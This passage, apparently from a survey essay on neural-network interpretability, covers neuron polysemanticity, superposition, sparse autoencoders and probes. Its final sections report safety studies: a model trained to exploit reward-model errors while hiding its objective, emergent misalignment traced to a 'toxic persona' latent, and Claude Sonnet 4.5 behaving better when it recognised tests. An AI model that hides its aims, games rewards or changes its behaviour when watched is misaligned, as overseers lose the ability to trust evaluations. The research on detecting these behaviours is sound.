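Whether two networks share an algorithm also depends on how abstractly one describes it. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on clock addition could learn two quite different circuits, the "clock" and the "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one in every set.

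*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also argues that the circuits are related, because the inputs to their neurons form equivalent shapes. These papers weaken the best-known counterexample to universality, but they do so by describing the circuits more abstractly, so a researcher who knows the template still doesn't know which weights to edit in a particular network.

A similar pattern appears in larger models. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two language models for computer code. Both models had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts at different depths and built up the circuits differently over the layers. With only two models, the study can't determine which difference in their training was responsible.

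Some circuits may look different only because the models use different coordinates. Suppose one model represents plural nouns as (1, 0) and the past tense as (0, 1), and another represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Rotating the first model's space by 90 degrees makes both directions match. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that features in networks with different seeds match after such a rotation. If so, a direction used for steering in one model should work in the other once rotated, while methods that compare weights should transfer less well. The evidence comes from a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M, so the result may not hold for large models. Rotation also can't explain why so few of GPT-2's neurons recur, since MLP layers, unlike the residual stream, can't be freely rotated.

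### High-low frequency detectors in mice

Olah and colleagues suggested a more demanding test, in which artificial networks would predict an unknown feature and biologists would then find it in brains. Such a finding would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors couldn't provide this test because researchers had already found them in animals, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes. But some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

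Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, report a similar result. They recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to generate 20 images per neuron that were as different as possible while each still produced at least 85% of the neuron's strongest predicted response. When the mice saw these images, the same neurons responded at about 75% of that level.

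The differences between a neuron's 20 images show what doesn't affect its response. For many neurons, one part of the image could contain any piece of a certain texture, while the other part had to contain a fixed pattern. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the part that could vary had finer detail. Ding and colleagues say that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors and may help mice detect the boundaries of objects. One of them, Sophia Sanborn, had earlier discussed links to neuroscience with Olah's team. But a program found the images by searching, so the researchers hadn't put in the two-part structure by hand.

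Features found in a convolutional network trained to imitate neurons might come from the network rather than the neurons, so the recordings from mice are especially important. They support the two-part structure, since images built from one fixed part and one textured part produced 86% as much activity as the original 20, while images made entirely of texture produced only 31%.

The evidence about boundaries is less direct. Ding and colleagues filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with different stripes, and used the network to predict which images each neuron would prefer. For 99% of neurons, the predicted image contained a boundary. The stripes on the two sides differed only in width for 39% of neurons, only in orientation for 22%, and in both for 38%. They did not show these striped images to the mice.

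The match with InceptionV1 is close but incomplete. InceptionV1's detectors respond to coarse and fine patterns almost regardless of orientation, whereas the mouse neurons respond only when one side contains a particular pattern. The feature also seems far more common in mice, since only 15 of the 256 neurons in InceptionV1's module 3a belong to the high-low frequency family.

The resemblance so far is also only between features, not circuits. Ding and colleagues examined 706 connected pairs of mouse neurons and found that the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation than the sending neuron. But to test for InceptionV1's circuit, researchers would have to find out whether neurons for fine and coarse patterns excite and inhibit the mouse neurons in the same arrangement as in InceptionV1.

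## Can a network be understood without a sparse autoencoder?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that they gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In* and was the lead author of *Curve detectors*, and he writes that the original evidence for superposition had convinced him too. His main claim, which he presents as a working hypothesis, is that neurons rarely mix unrelated things, so researchers can study a network directly instead of training a second one to untangle it.

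### The vision examples again

*Zoom In* describes a clean car detector that seemed to spread its feature across a set of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cammarata and Olah, who found this circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network reads the combination. If so, the network isn't using the dog neurons to store the car feature, and he attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation. He never saw another circuit like it, and to his knowledge nobody has published one.

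The other famous example is the neuron that responds to cats and cars. Olah and colleagues argued that it wasn't detecting some subtle property the two share. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Drawings of plain V shapes could help decide between these explanations, as drawings of curves did for neuron 379.

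InceptionV1's last layer had looked even worse, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the weak tools researchers had for examining the later layers, and the network's architecture, which he says made those layers "overflow". He trained a version with newer architectural improvements, intended only to help deep layers learn, and kept the model size and training data the same. In the new version, he finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

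This result is surprising because Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found in 2023 that newer vision models were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. But the models they compared differed in many ways at once, and they measured how well people could predict a neuron's activations from a few images. Cammarata's comparison better isolates the effect of architecture, though it depends more on what he counts as easy to interpret.

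Cammarata also trained the improved network at sizes that differ by a factor of 300. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have the most confusing neurons. He reports that their neurons were just less specific. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has a neuron for each. This is better evidence against superposition in these networks than the reinterpretation of two old examples, because the two hypotheses make different predictions about small networks. It doesn't show that language models behave the same way, since they have to represent far more rare facts than an image classifier with 1,000 categories.

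### How a neuron grows

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining cases that look polysemantic come from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts responding to something related, then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings.

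Superposition would instead group features because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere. Knowing one of a neuron's meanings would then reveal almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, a neuron's meanings develop over the course of training, and researchers can track them by saving copies of the network along the way. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret, he saw them begin to respond to related features as well.

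Two problems remain. First, a person can connect almost any two things with enough steps, so finding a plausible chain between a neuron's meanings afterwards is weak evidence that they are related. In a stronger test, people would try to tell the neuron's real meanings from a shuffled set. Second, a neuron can make a circuit hard to read even if its meanings are related. A positive weight from the "diy" neuron to a later one might exist because of spelling or because of home repairs, which is the same ambiguity that made the cat-and-car neuron a problem.

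### Neuron poles

Many current language models use gated neurons, which make two weighted sums of their inputs, g and u, and multiply them after applying a smooth relative of ReLU to g:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ)

If g is 2, SiLU(g) is about 1.76, so the activation is 5.3 when u is 3 and −5.3 when u is −3. If g is −4, SiLU(g) is only −0.07, so the gate is nearly closed and the activation is small whatever the sign of u. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector w to the residual stream. When g is 2, it therefore adds 5.3w if u is 3 and subtracts 5.3w if u is −3. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles and treats them separately.

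In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and they don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Earlier figures for neurons were very different. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues' median score for a neuron was 0, and the OpenAI project on automatic labels, which Cammarata had started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

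Part of the difference comes from counting poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron, rather than whole neurons. The neurons in Bricken and colleagues' model used ReLU, so they had only a positive side. A gated neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative would count as two poles with one meaning each, although older studies would have called it polysemantic. If 90% of poles have one meaning and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one meaning on each side. Counting poles is still reasonable, because the two signs have opposite effects on the residual stream and later layers can tell them apart.

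The 90% also depends on how many weak activations the researchers include. In Cammarata's example, a neuron for the *Titanic* activates more weakly for stories about other voyages and for steam engines. He says the share also changes with what someone considers to be one thing, and he warns against treating it as precise. When he looked more closely at strong activations in small samples, about 97% of cases weren't arbitrary mixtures.

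But strong activations can't settle the argument, which depends on whether the weak activations matter to the model's computation. In the toy models that computed absolute values, many neurons had one main feature and several weaker ones, so their strongest activations looked clean despite superposition.

### Reactions

The essay attracted a lot of attention and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports objections from three researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay hardly more than a hunch and thought the underlying problems were as difficult as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the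 work interesting but thought it didn't change the big picture of interpretability much.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't directly contradict each other. Researchers could have a good label for nearly every neuron and still not know how the neurons work together to write a proof or decide to refuse a request. Cammarata acknowledged that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's complaint about evidence was easier to answer, and Goodfire published a technical study three weeks after the news report.

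### Goodfire's tests

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

To test whether weak activations matter, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They call the effect on its capabilities modest, and the result does suggest that most of what these neurons do depends on their strongest activations. But small changes in loss can correspond to large differences between models. If ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by about a tenth, as in the earlier example, a rise of 2.9% is like losing roughly half the compute.

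They then looked at what each neuron does in circuits. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones used it, and grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping by connections improves on reading top examples because passages that look unrelated may lead to the same computation. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their conclusion is more cautious than the title of Cammarata's essay.

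Finally, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

- Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these into the network in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
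- An agent used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least informative of these results, because random text seldom contains near misses. The overly broad label "stop" once received a high score for this reason. The simulation is a harder test, because a vague description would predict activations in the wrong places and repair less of the damage. The newly written text is also good evidence, because it tests the descriptions on inputs that the researchers didn't use to find them. It shows that a description identifies something that excites the neuron, but not that it identifies everything that does.

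A method this flexible might produce convincing descriptions of anything. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and they want researchers to test every finding against an explicit alternative.

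A natural baseline for a neuron is a random direction in the same layer. Bau and colleagues made this comparison in AlexNet, where rotating a layer removed 80% of the concepts that had a detector. Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes. But their main figures, including the 73% and the 95%, are for neurons alone, so they don't measure how much more readable a neuron is than a random direction.

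The results may also depend on what text the researchers used. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory of neurons should be judged by whether it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, since unexpected behaviour is the main reason to interpret models. It suggests trying gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A neuron could have one clear function on ordinary web pages and a different one on such inputs.

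### How many neurons does a model need?

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured the smallest share of neurons that a model could keep on each token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many. In the other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models also needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

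| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone trying to follow a computation, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the total. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active latents on an average token. But they left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, so the count of active latents was low partly because the SAEs were incomplete.

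In the model that Goodfire tested, each layer has a shared expert that is always on, besides the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, and their figure of 7.8% for the share of active neurons kept does not include it. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share was about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

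They also noticed that the router can make an expert's neurons look selective. If it sends an expert only tokens from computer code, all of that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in code. In two models with experts, they grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

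This evidence shows that "sparse" is a relative term and that larger models have more to interpret on every token. It doesn't test Cammarata's claim that 90% of poles have one main function, because a neuron can be active often and still have a clear meaning.

### Circuits made of neurons

Describing each neuron is more useful if small groups of neurons also explain what a model does. Earlier evidence was discouraging, because Marks and colleagues needed many more neurons than latents to reproduce a model's subject-verb agreement.

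Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found that MLP neurons gave circuits as sparse as those from SAEs, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on the same agreement tests. The results differ mainly because the two groups meant different things by "neuron". Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP layers, which have a privileged basis, while Marks and colleagues used the entries of the vectors that each component adds to the residual stream, which do not.

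The Llama 3.1 8B circuit mentioned earlier, which gets from a city to the capital of its state, also consists of neurons. Small groups of neurons each carried out one step, and steering them changed the answer. Unlike the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it needed no extra network and left no error nodes for the MLP layers. At least on this prompt, a transcoder wasn't needed to find the intermediate step.

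In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest why neurons had seemed harder to interpret than they are. Researchers usually label a neuron by the text that activates it, but Shone and Dunlap also examined what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel of John. Judged only by the text that activates it, this neuron would look clearly polysemantic.

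In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers.

Because of the words "at once", a neuron could contribute one concept in one sentence and an unrelated one in another, and still pass. The John neuron would be a poor detector of Bible passages, since it also responds to discussions of password security. Reading neurons by their output helps explain an answer the model has given, but it doesn't make every neuron a reliable sign of what a text is about.

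### Superposition in the residual stream

The residual stream may not be readable even if neurons are. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In total, 384 neurons write to the stream for every dimension, which is too many for their output vectors to all be at right angles to one another.

This is part of the reason for a middle position that Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, defends. Linda Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, at least in models that are well trained and close to full capacity. A model with room to spare wouldn't need to compress anything. She gives four reasons:

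1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
2. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
3. Using extra neurons to correct the errors is probably not worth the cost.
4. A method called VPD, described below, finds fewer separate mechanisms in MLP layers than there are neurons.

A rough calculation illustrates the first reason. In a stream of 512 dimensions, the dot product between two features' directions is typically about ±0.04. If 25 other features are active with a strength of 1, their effects partly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.2. A bias can keep an error of this size from activating a neuron that detects one feature. But if the neuron represents several features, its output is ambiguous even when its input contains no error, and later layers have to handle both kinds of error.

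Some earlier results fit this view. Adler and Shavit proved that computing features requires far more neurons than storing them requires dimensions, so superposition should be more useful in the stream than in the neurons. Small networks trained with squared error computed only as many features as they had neurons, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had to change the loss to get more. But the same work shows that computation in superposition is possible, and language models are trained with a different loss from the two they tried. Linsefors's view is reasonable, but she offers it as a belief, and no experiment has yet confirmed it in a large model.

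Even if she is right, clean neurons won't make a network's weights easy to read. Neurons that share the residual stream can have large weights between them by accident, as transcoder latents do. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call these interference weights and point out that they would exist even with a perfect list of features. For example, a neuron for French recipes might have a large weight to one for tax law, but that weight never matters because the two neurons are never active together.

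Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study the problem. They scored each connection by how much it affects the model's output and by whether it helps. In an earlier toy model, a connection's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the researchers trained the network to learn. If this works in larger models, researchers could remove the accidental connections and keep the rest.

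### Training with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network to have few connections. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few input and output connections. This discourages superposition, because spreading a feature over many neurons takes many weights.

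The researchers trained small models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. At the same overall loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

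The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP layer is active for any quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as a key, to select where to attend, and copies the second as a value, which determines which mark the model produces. Deleting these few connections made the model fail at the task.

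In a second circuit, the model decides how many brackets should close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. This average gets smaller as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would lose track of how deeply nested a long list was. The prediction was correct, and this is the kind of test that *Zoom In* had asked for.

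A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model with the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For a given number of nonzero weights, larger models were both more capable and more interpretable, so the trade-off between capability and interpretability improves with size, but nobody could currently train a leading model this way. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate between their activations at each layer. The results were preliminary and would have to become much stronger before researchers could use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, because the two might do the same task differently.

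### Decomposing the weights

SAEs split up a network's activations, but Lee Sharkey and colleagues, first at Apollo Research and then at Goodfire, have developed methods that split up its weights. Sharkey helped introduce SAEs for language models in 2022. One of his reasons for seeking another approach, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, is that some models represent the days of the week as a circle. A list of active latents doesn't record the circle's shape. The weights carry out the rotation from one day to the next, so a method that splits them up might find that rotation as a single component.

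The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (January 2025), looked for pieces that add up to the network's original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input and each as simple as possible. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including a toy model of superposition, but was slow and sensitive to its settings. Stochastic parameter decomposition, published later that year, is cheaper. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

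W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads the input along one direction, v_c, and writes the result along another, u_c. There are many ways to split a matrix into such pieces. For example, a matrix that passes on a vector of two numbers unchanged is the sum of a piece that passes on the first number and a piece that passes on the second. It is also the sum of a piece that works along (0.71, 0.71) and one that works along (0.71, −0.71). If every input lies along one of those two diagonals, the second split is better because each input needs only one piece instead of two.

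To find such a description, a small network estimates the importance g of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 may be kept, weakened or removed. The network's output has to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty keeps the importances low. A piece therefore counts as unused only if the output stays the same however much of it is removed, which is a stricter test than a single ablation.

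This method has an advantage over an SAE because its pieces are parts of the model's own weights. An SAE can have a latent for a pattern in the text that the model never uses, but this method assigns zero importance to a piece that doesn't affect the output. It still favors descriptions that use fewer pieces, much as an SAE does, so it could also combine pieces that usually work together. Recovering known mechanisms in toy models doesn't rule this out for a language model, where nobody knows the right answer.

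Goodfire's VPD, a newer method, applies parameter decomposition to a language model. Linsefors's fourth reason is that VPD found fewer pieces in use in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If those layers computed many more things than they have neurons, a good decomposition should find more pieces than neurons. The count supports her view but isn't conclusive, because the decomposition might miss mechanisms that are rarely needed, as SAEs miss rare features.

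Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that different parts of a transformer may need different methods. He considers MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already, and expects parameter decomposition to be most useful for attention. He still expects researchers to need some kind of learned dictionary for the residual stream, but one whose units are subspaces of several dimensions instead of single directions. In a vision model, for example, one such subspace represents rabbits, with the ears in one part of it and the face in another.

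## What has feature-level interpretation been useful for?

An SAE might help someone detect a harmful request or explain strange behaviour even if its latents aren't the model's own units. But large dictionaries take a lot of resources to train and label, so it matters whether a method that needs fewer would work as well. In 2025 several groups of researchers made that comparison, and SAEs often did worse.

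### Detecting harmful requests

The usual rival is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation vector x by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

A probe with weights of (1, −2) and a bias of −0.5 gives the vector (3, 0) a total of 2.5 and a probability of 92%, and gives (3, 1) a total of 0.5 and a probability of 62%. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples, so a probe finds a direction only for a property that someone has already chosen.

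In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes could detect when a user of Gemma 2 9B wanted to cause harm. They expected probes on SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that uses every entry of the activation vector can pick up accidental cues in its training data, while one limited to a few latents should have to rely on the relevant concepts.

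They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some test prompts contained new jailbreaks, wording designed to get around a model's safety training. Others quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to do something harmless with it, such as repeating it in capitals.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, a probe did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original vectors, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

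The SAEs did help expose flaws in the data. One of the latents that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected such flaws before the comparison, which helped the linear probe too, so the results slightly understate what the SAEs contributed.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 datasets. They chose four difficult conditions where SAEs might help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. On average, linear probes beat SAE probes in all four. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods and picking the most promising method for each dataset did not consistently improve results.

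Some of the SAEs' other successes were also easy to match. A single latent for grammatical sentences was about as accurate as the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, which exposed how many of those labels were wrong. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such labeling errors with ordinary probes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers describe a pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared once they had worked hard on the alternative.

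Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, replied to the DeepMind team that probing is a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise better, because the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues had also become less sure that an ideal SAE should perform better. This is a good objection to the comparison on unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't explain why information is missing from the reconstructions.

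### AxBench

A direction can be used to steer a model as well as to detect a concept. In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford University published AxBench, a benchmark that tests both. They compared methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, a choice that should have favoured the SAEs.

The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is their harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, but the score is zero if any rating is zero, as when an answer keeps mentioning the concept but ignores the question.

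| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Direction trained on labelled examples for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The difference of means is the average activation vector on passages with the concept minus the average on passages without it. It is about the simplest way to get a direction, and it beat the SAE latents on both tasks. The best way to steer the model was to ask it to include the concept.

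Wrong labels explain much of the SAEs' poor detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept, the detection score rose to about 0.92. Selecting latents this way removes the main advantage of an SAE, since the same examples could train a probe, and it didn't improve steering. The linear probe steered even worse than the SAE latents, so a direction that detects a concept well may be bad for steering a model to express it.

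### Choosing latents by what they do

Researchers usually label a latent by the text that activates it, which may be the wrong way to choose one for steering. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov reported later in 2025 that latents that clearly represent something in the input seldom have a strong matching effect on the output. Discarding latents with weak effects on the output made steering with SAEs two to three times as effective, and competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. In 2026 another group answered AxBench with the paper *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*.

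A research update that Anthropic published in May 2026 shows that latents with similar labels can have different functions. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner found two transcoder latents that both seemed to represent green. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent mainly fed later latents for numerical colour codes. When they asked for green's code, suppressing this latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to the code for blue.

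They then tested whether these later connections helped predict which latent would steer a model. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, with only one latent in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. The score was 0 if the right latent came first and 1 if it came last, so random rankings would average 0.5. Using only the text that most activated each latent, Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the later connections and the tokens that each latent promotes improved the score to 0.355.

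The improvement is modest and the sample is small. The experiment measured only how well Claude could pick the right latent, not whether the chosen latents steer better than a prompt or a difference of means.

### Discovering what nobody had thought to look for

All of these comparisons start with a known concept. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may be worse than other methods at acting on known concepts, but argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Someone has to think of a concept before they can collect labelled examples of it, whereas an SAE needs no labels. The question-mark latent is a small example of such a discovery, because Smith and colleagues weren't looking for punctuation.

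Researchers studying false answers found some latents that were active for people and things a model could recall facts about, and others that were active for those it couldn't. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer to a question it would normally decline, or claim ignorance when it could have answered correctly. These effects support the interpretation that the latents track whether the model can recall facts about a subject. Without an SAE, a researcher might not have thought to look for this distinction by building a dataset of familiar and unfamiliar names.

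Marks sees more value in using features to remove an unwanted concept when no labelled data can isolate it. His team tried to show this with an experiment on biographies of professors and nurses, which removed a gender cue without balanced training data. Marks has since acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. He still thinks the argument holds for cues that are harder to delete, but the experiment no longer provides much support for it.

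### The hidden-objective game

In March 2025 Marks and other researchers, mostly at Anthropic, described a game that tested discovery directly. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of them and to hide its reasons.

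Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth failed, but it could only prompt the model, without access to its activations or training data.

The game shows that people can uncover a hidden objective with such tools, but not that they needed an SAE. Searching the training data by meaning also led to the answer, so Marks counts the game among the cases where a simpler method did well. Bricken and other Anthropic researchers later gave the task to AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without them. The SAE may therefore have worked largely as a complicated way to search its training data.

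### Personas and emergent misalignment

OpenAI's most prominent use of SAEs for safety was to study emergent misalignment. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. That June, Miles Wang and other OpenAI researchers used an SAE to investigate its cause. They looked for latents that became more active after such training, then steered the model with each one to see which affected its behaviour.

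The most important latent was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original model give malicious answers, and turning it down made the retrained models give fewer. The researchers concluded that training on bad answers in one area had strengthened a type of character that the model had already learned from its training text.

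Controlling the behaviour didn't require an SAE. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found a single direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on malicious and ordinary answers. Removing that direction eliminated most of the malicious answers, even in models misaligned by other harmful data. The OpenAI team also found that retraining a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to correct it.

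The SAE contributed more to the explanation, since a difference of means comes without a label, but it wasn't the only source of evidence. After similar training, the reasoning that some OpenAI models wrote out before answering also mentioned a "bad boy persona". That evidence is available only when a model writes out its reasoning and describes it accurately.

### When a model knows it is being tested

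Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, which might have explained the fall. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

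The result is one of the best examples of the practical value of working with activations because it affected a real decision about a leading model. However, the direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Steering can also have side effects, so the model would not necessarily misbehave 8% of the time outside a test. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave worse.

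### Natural language autoencoders

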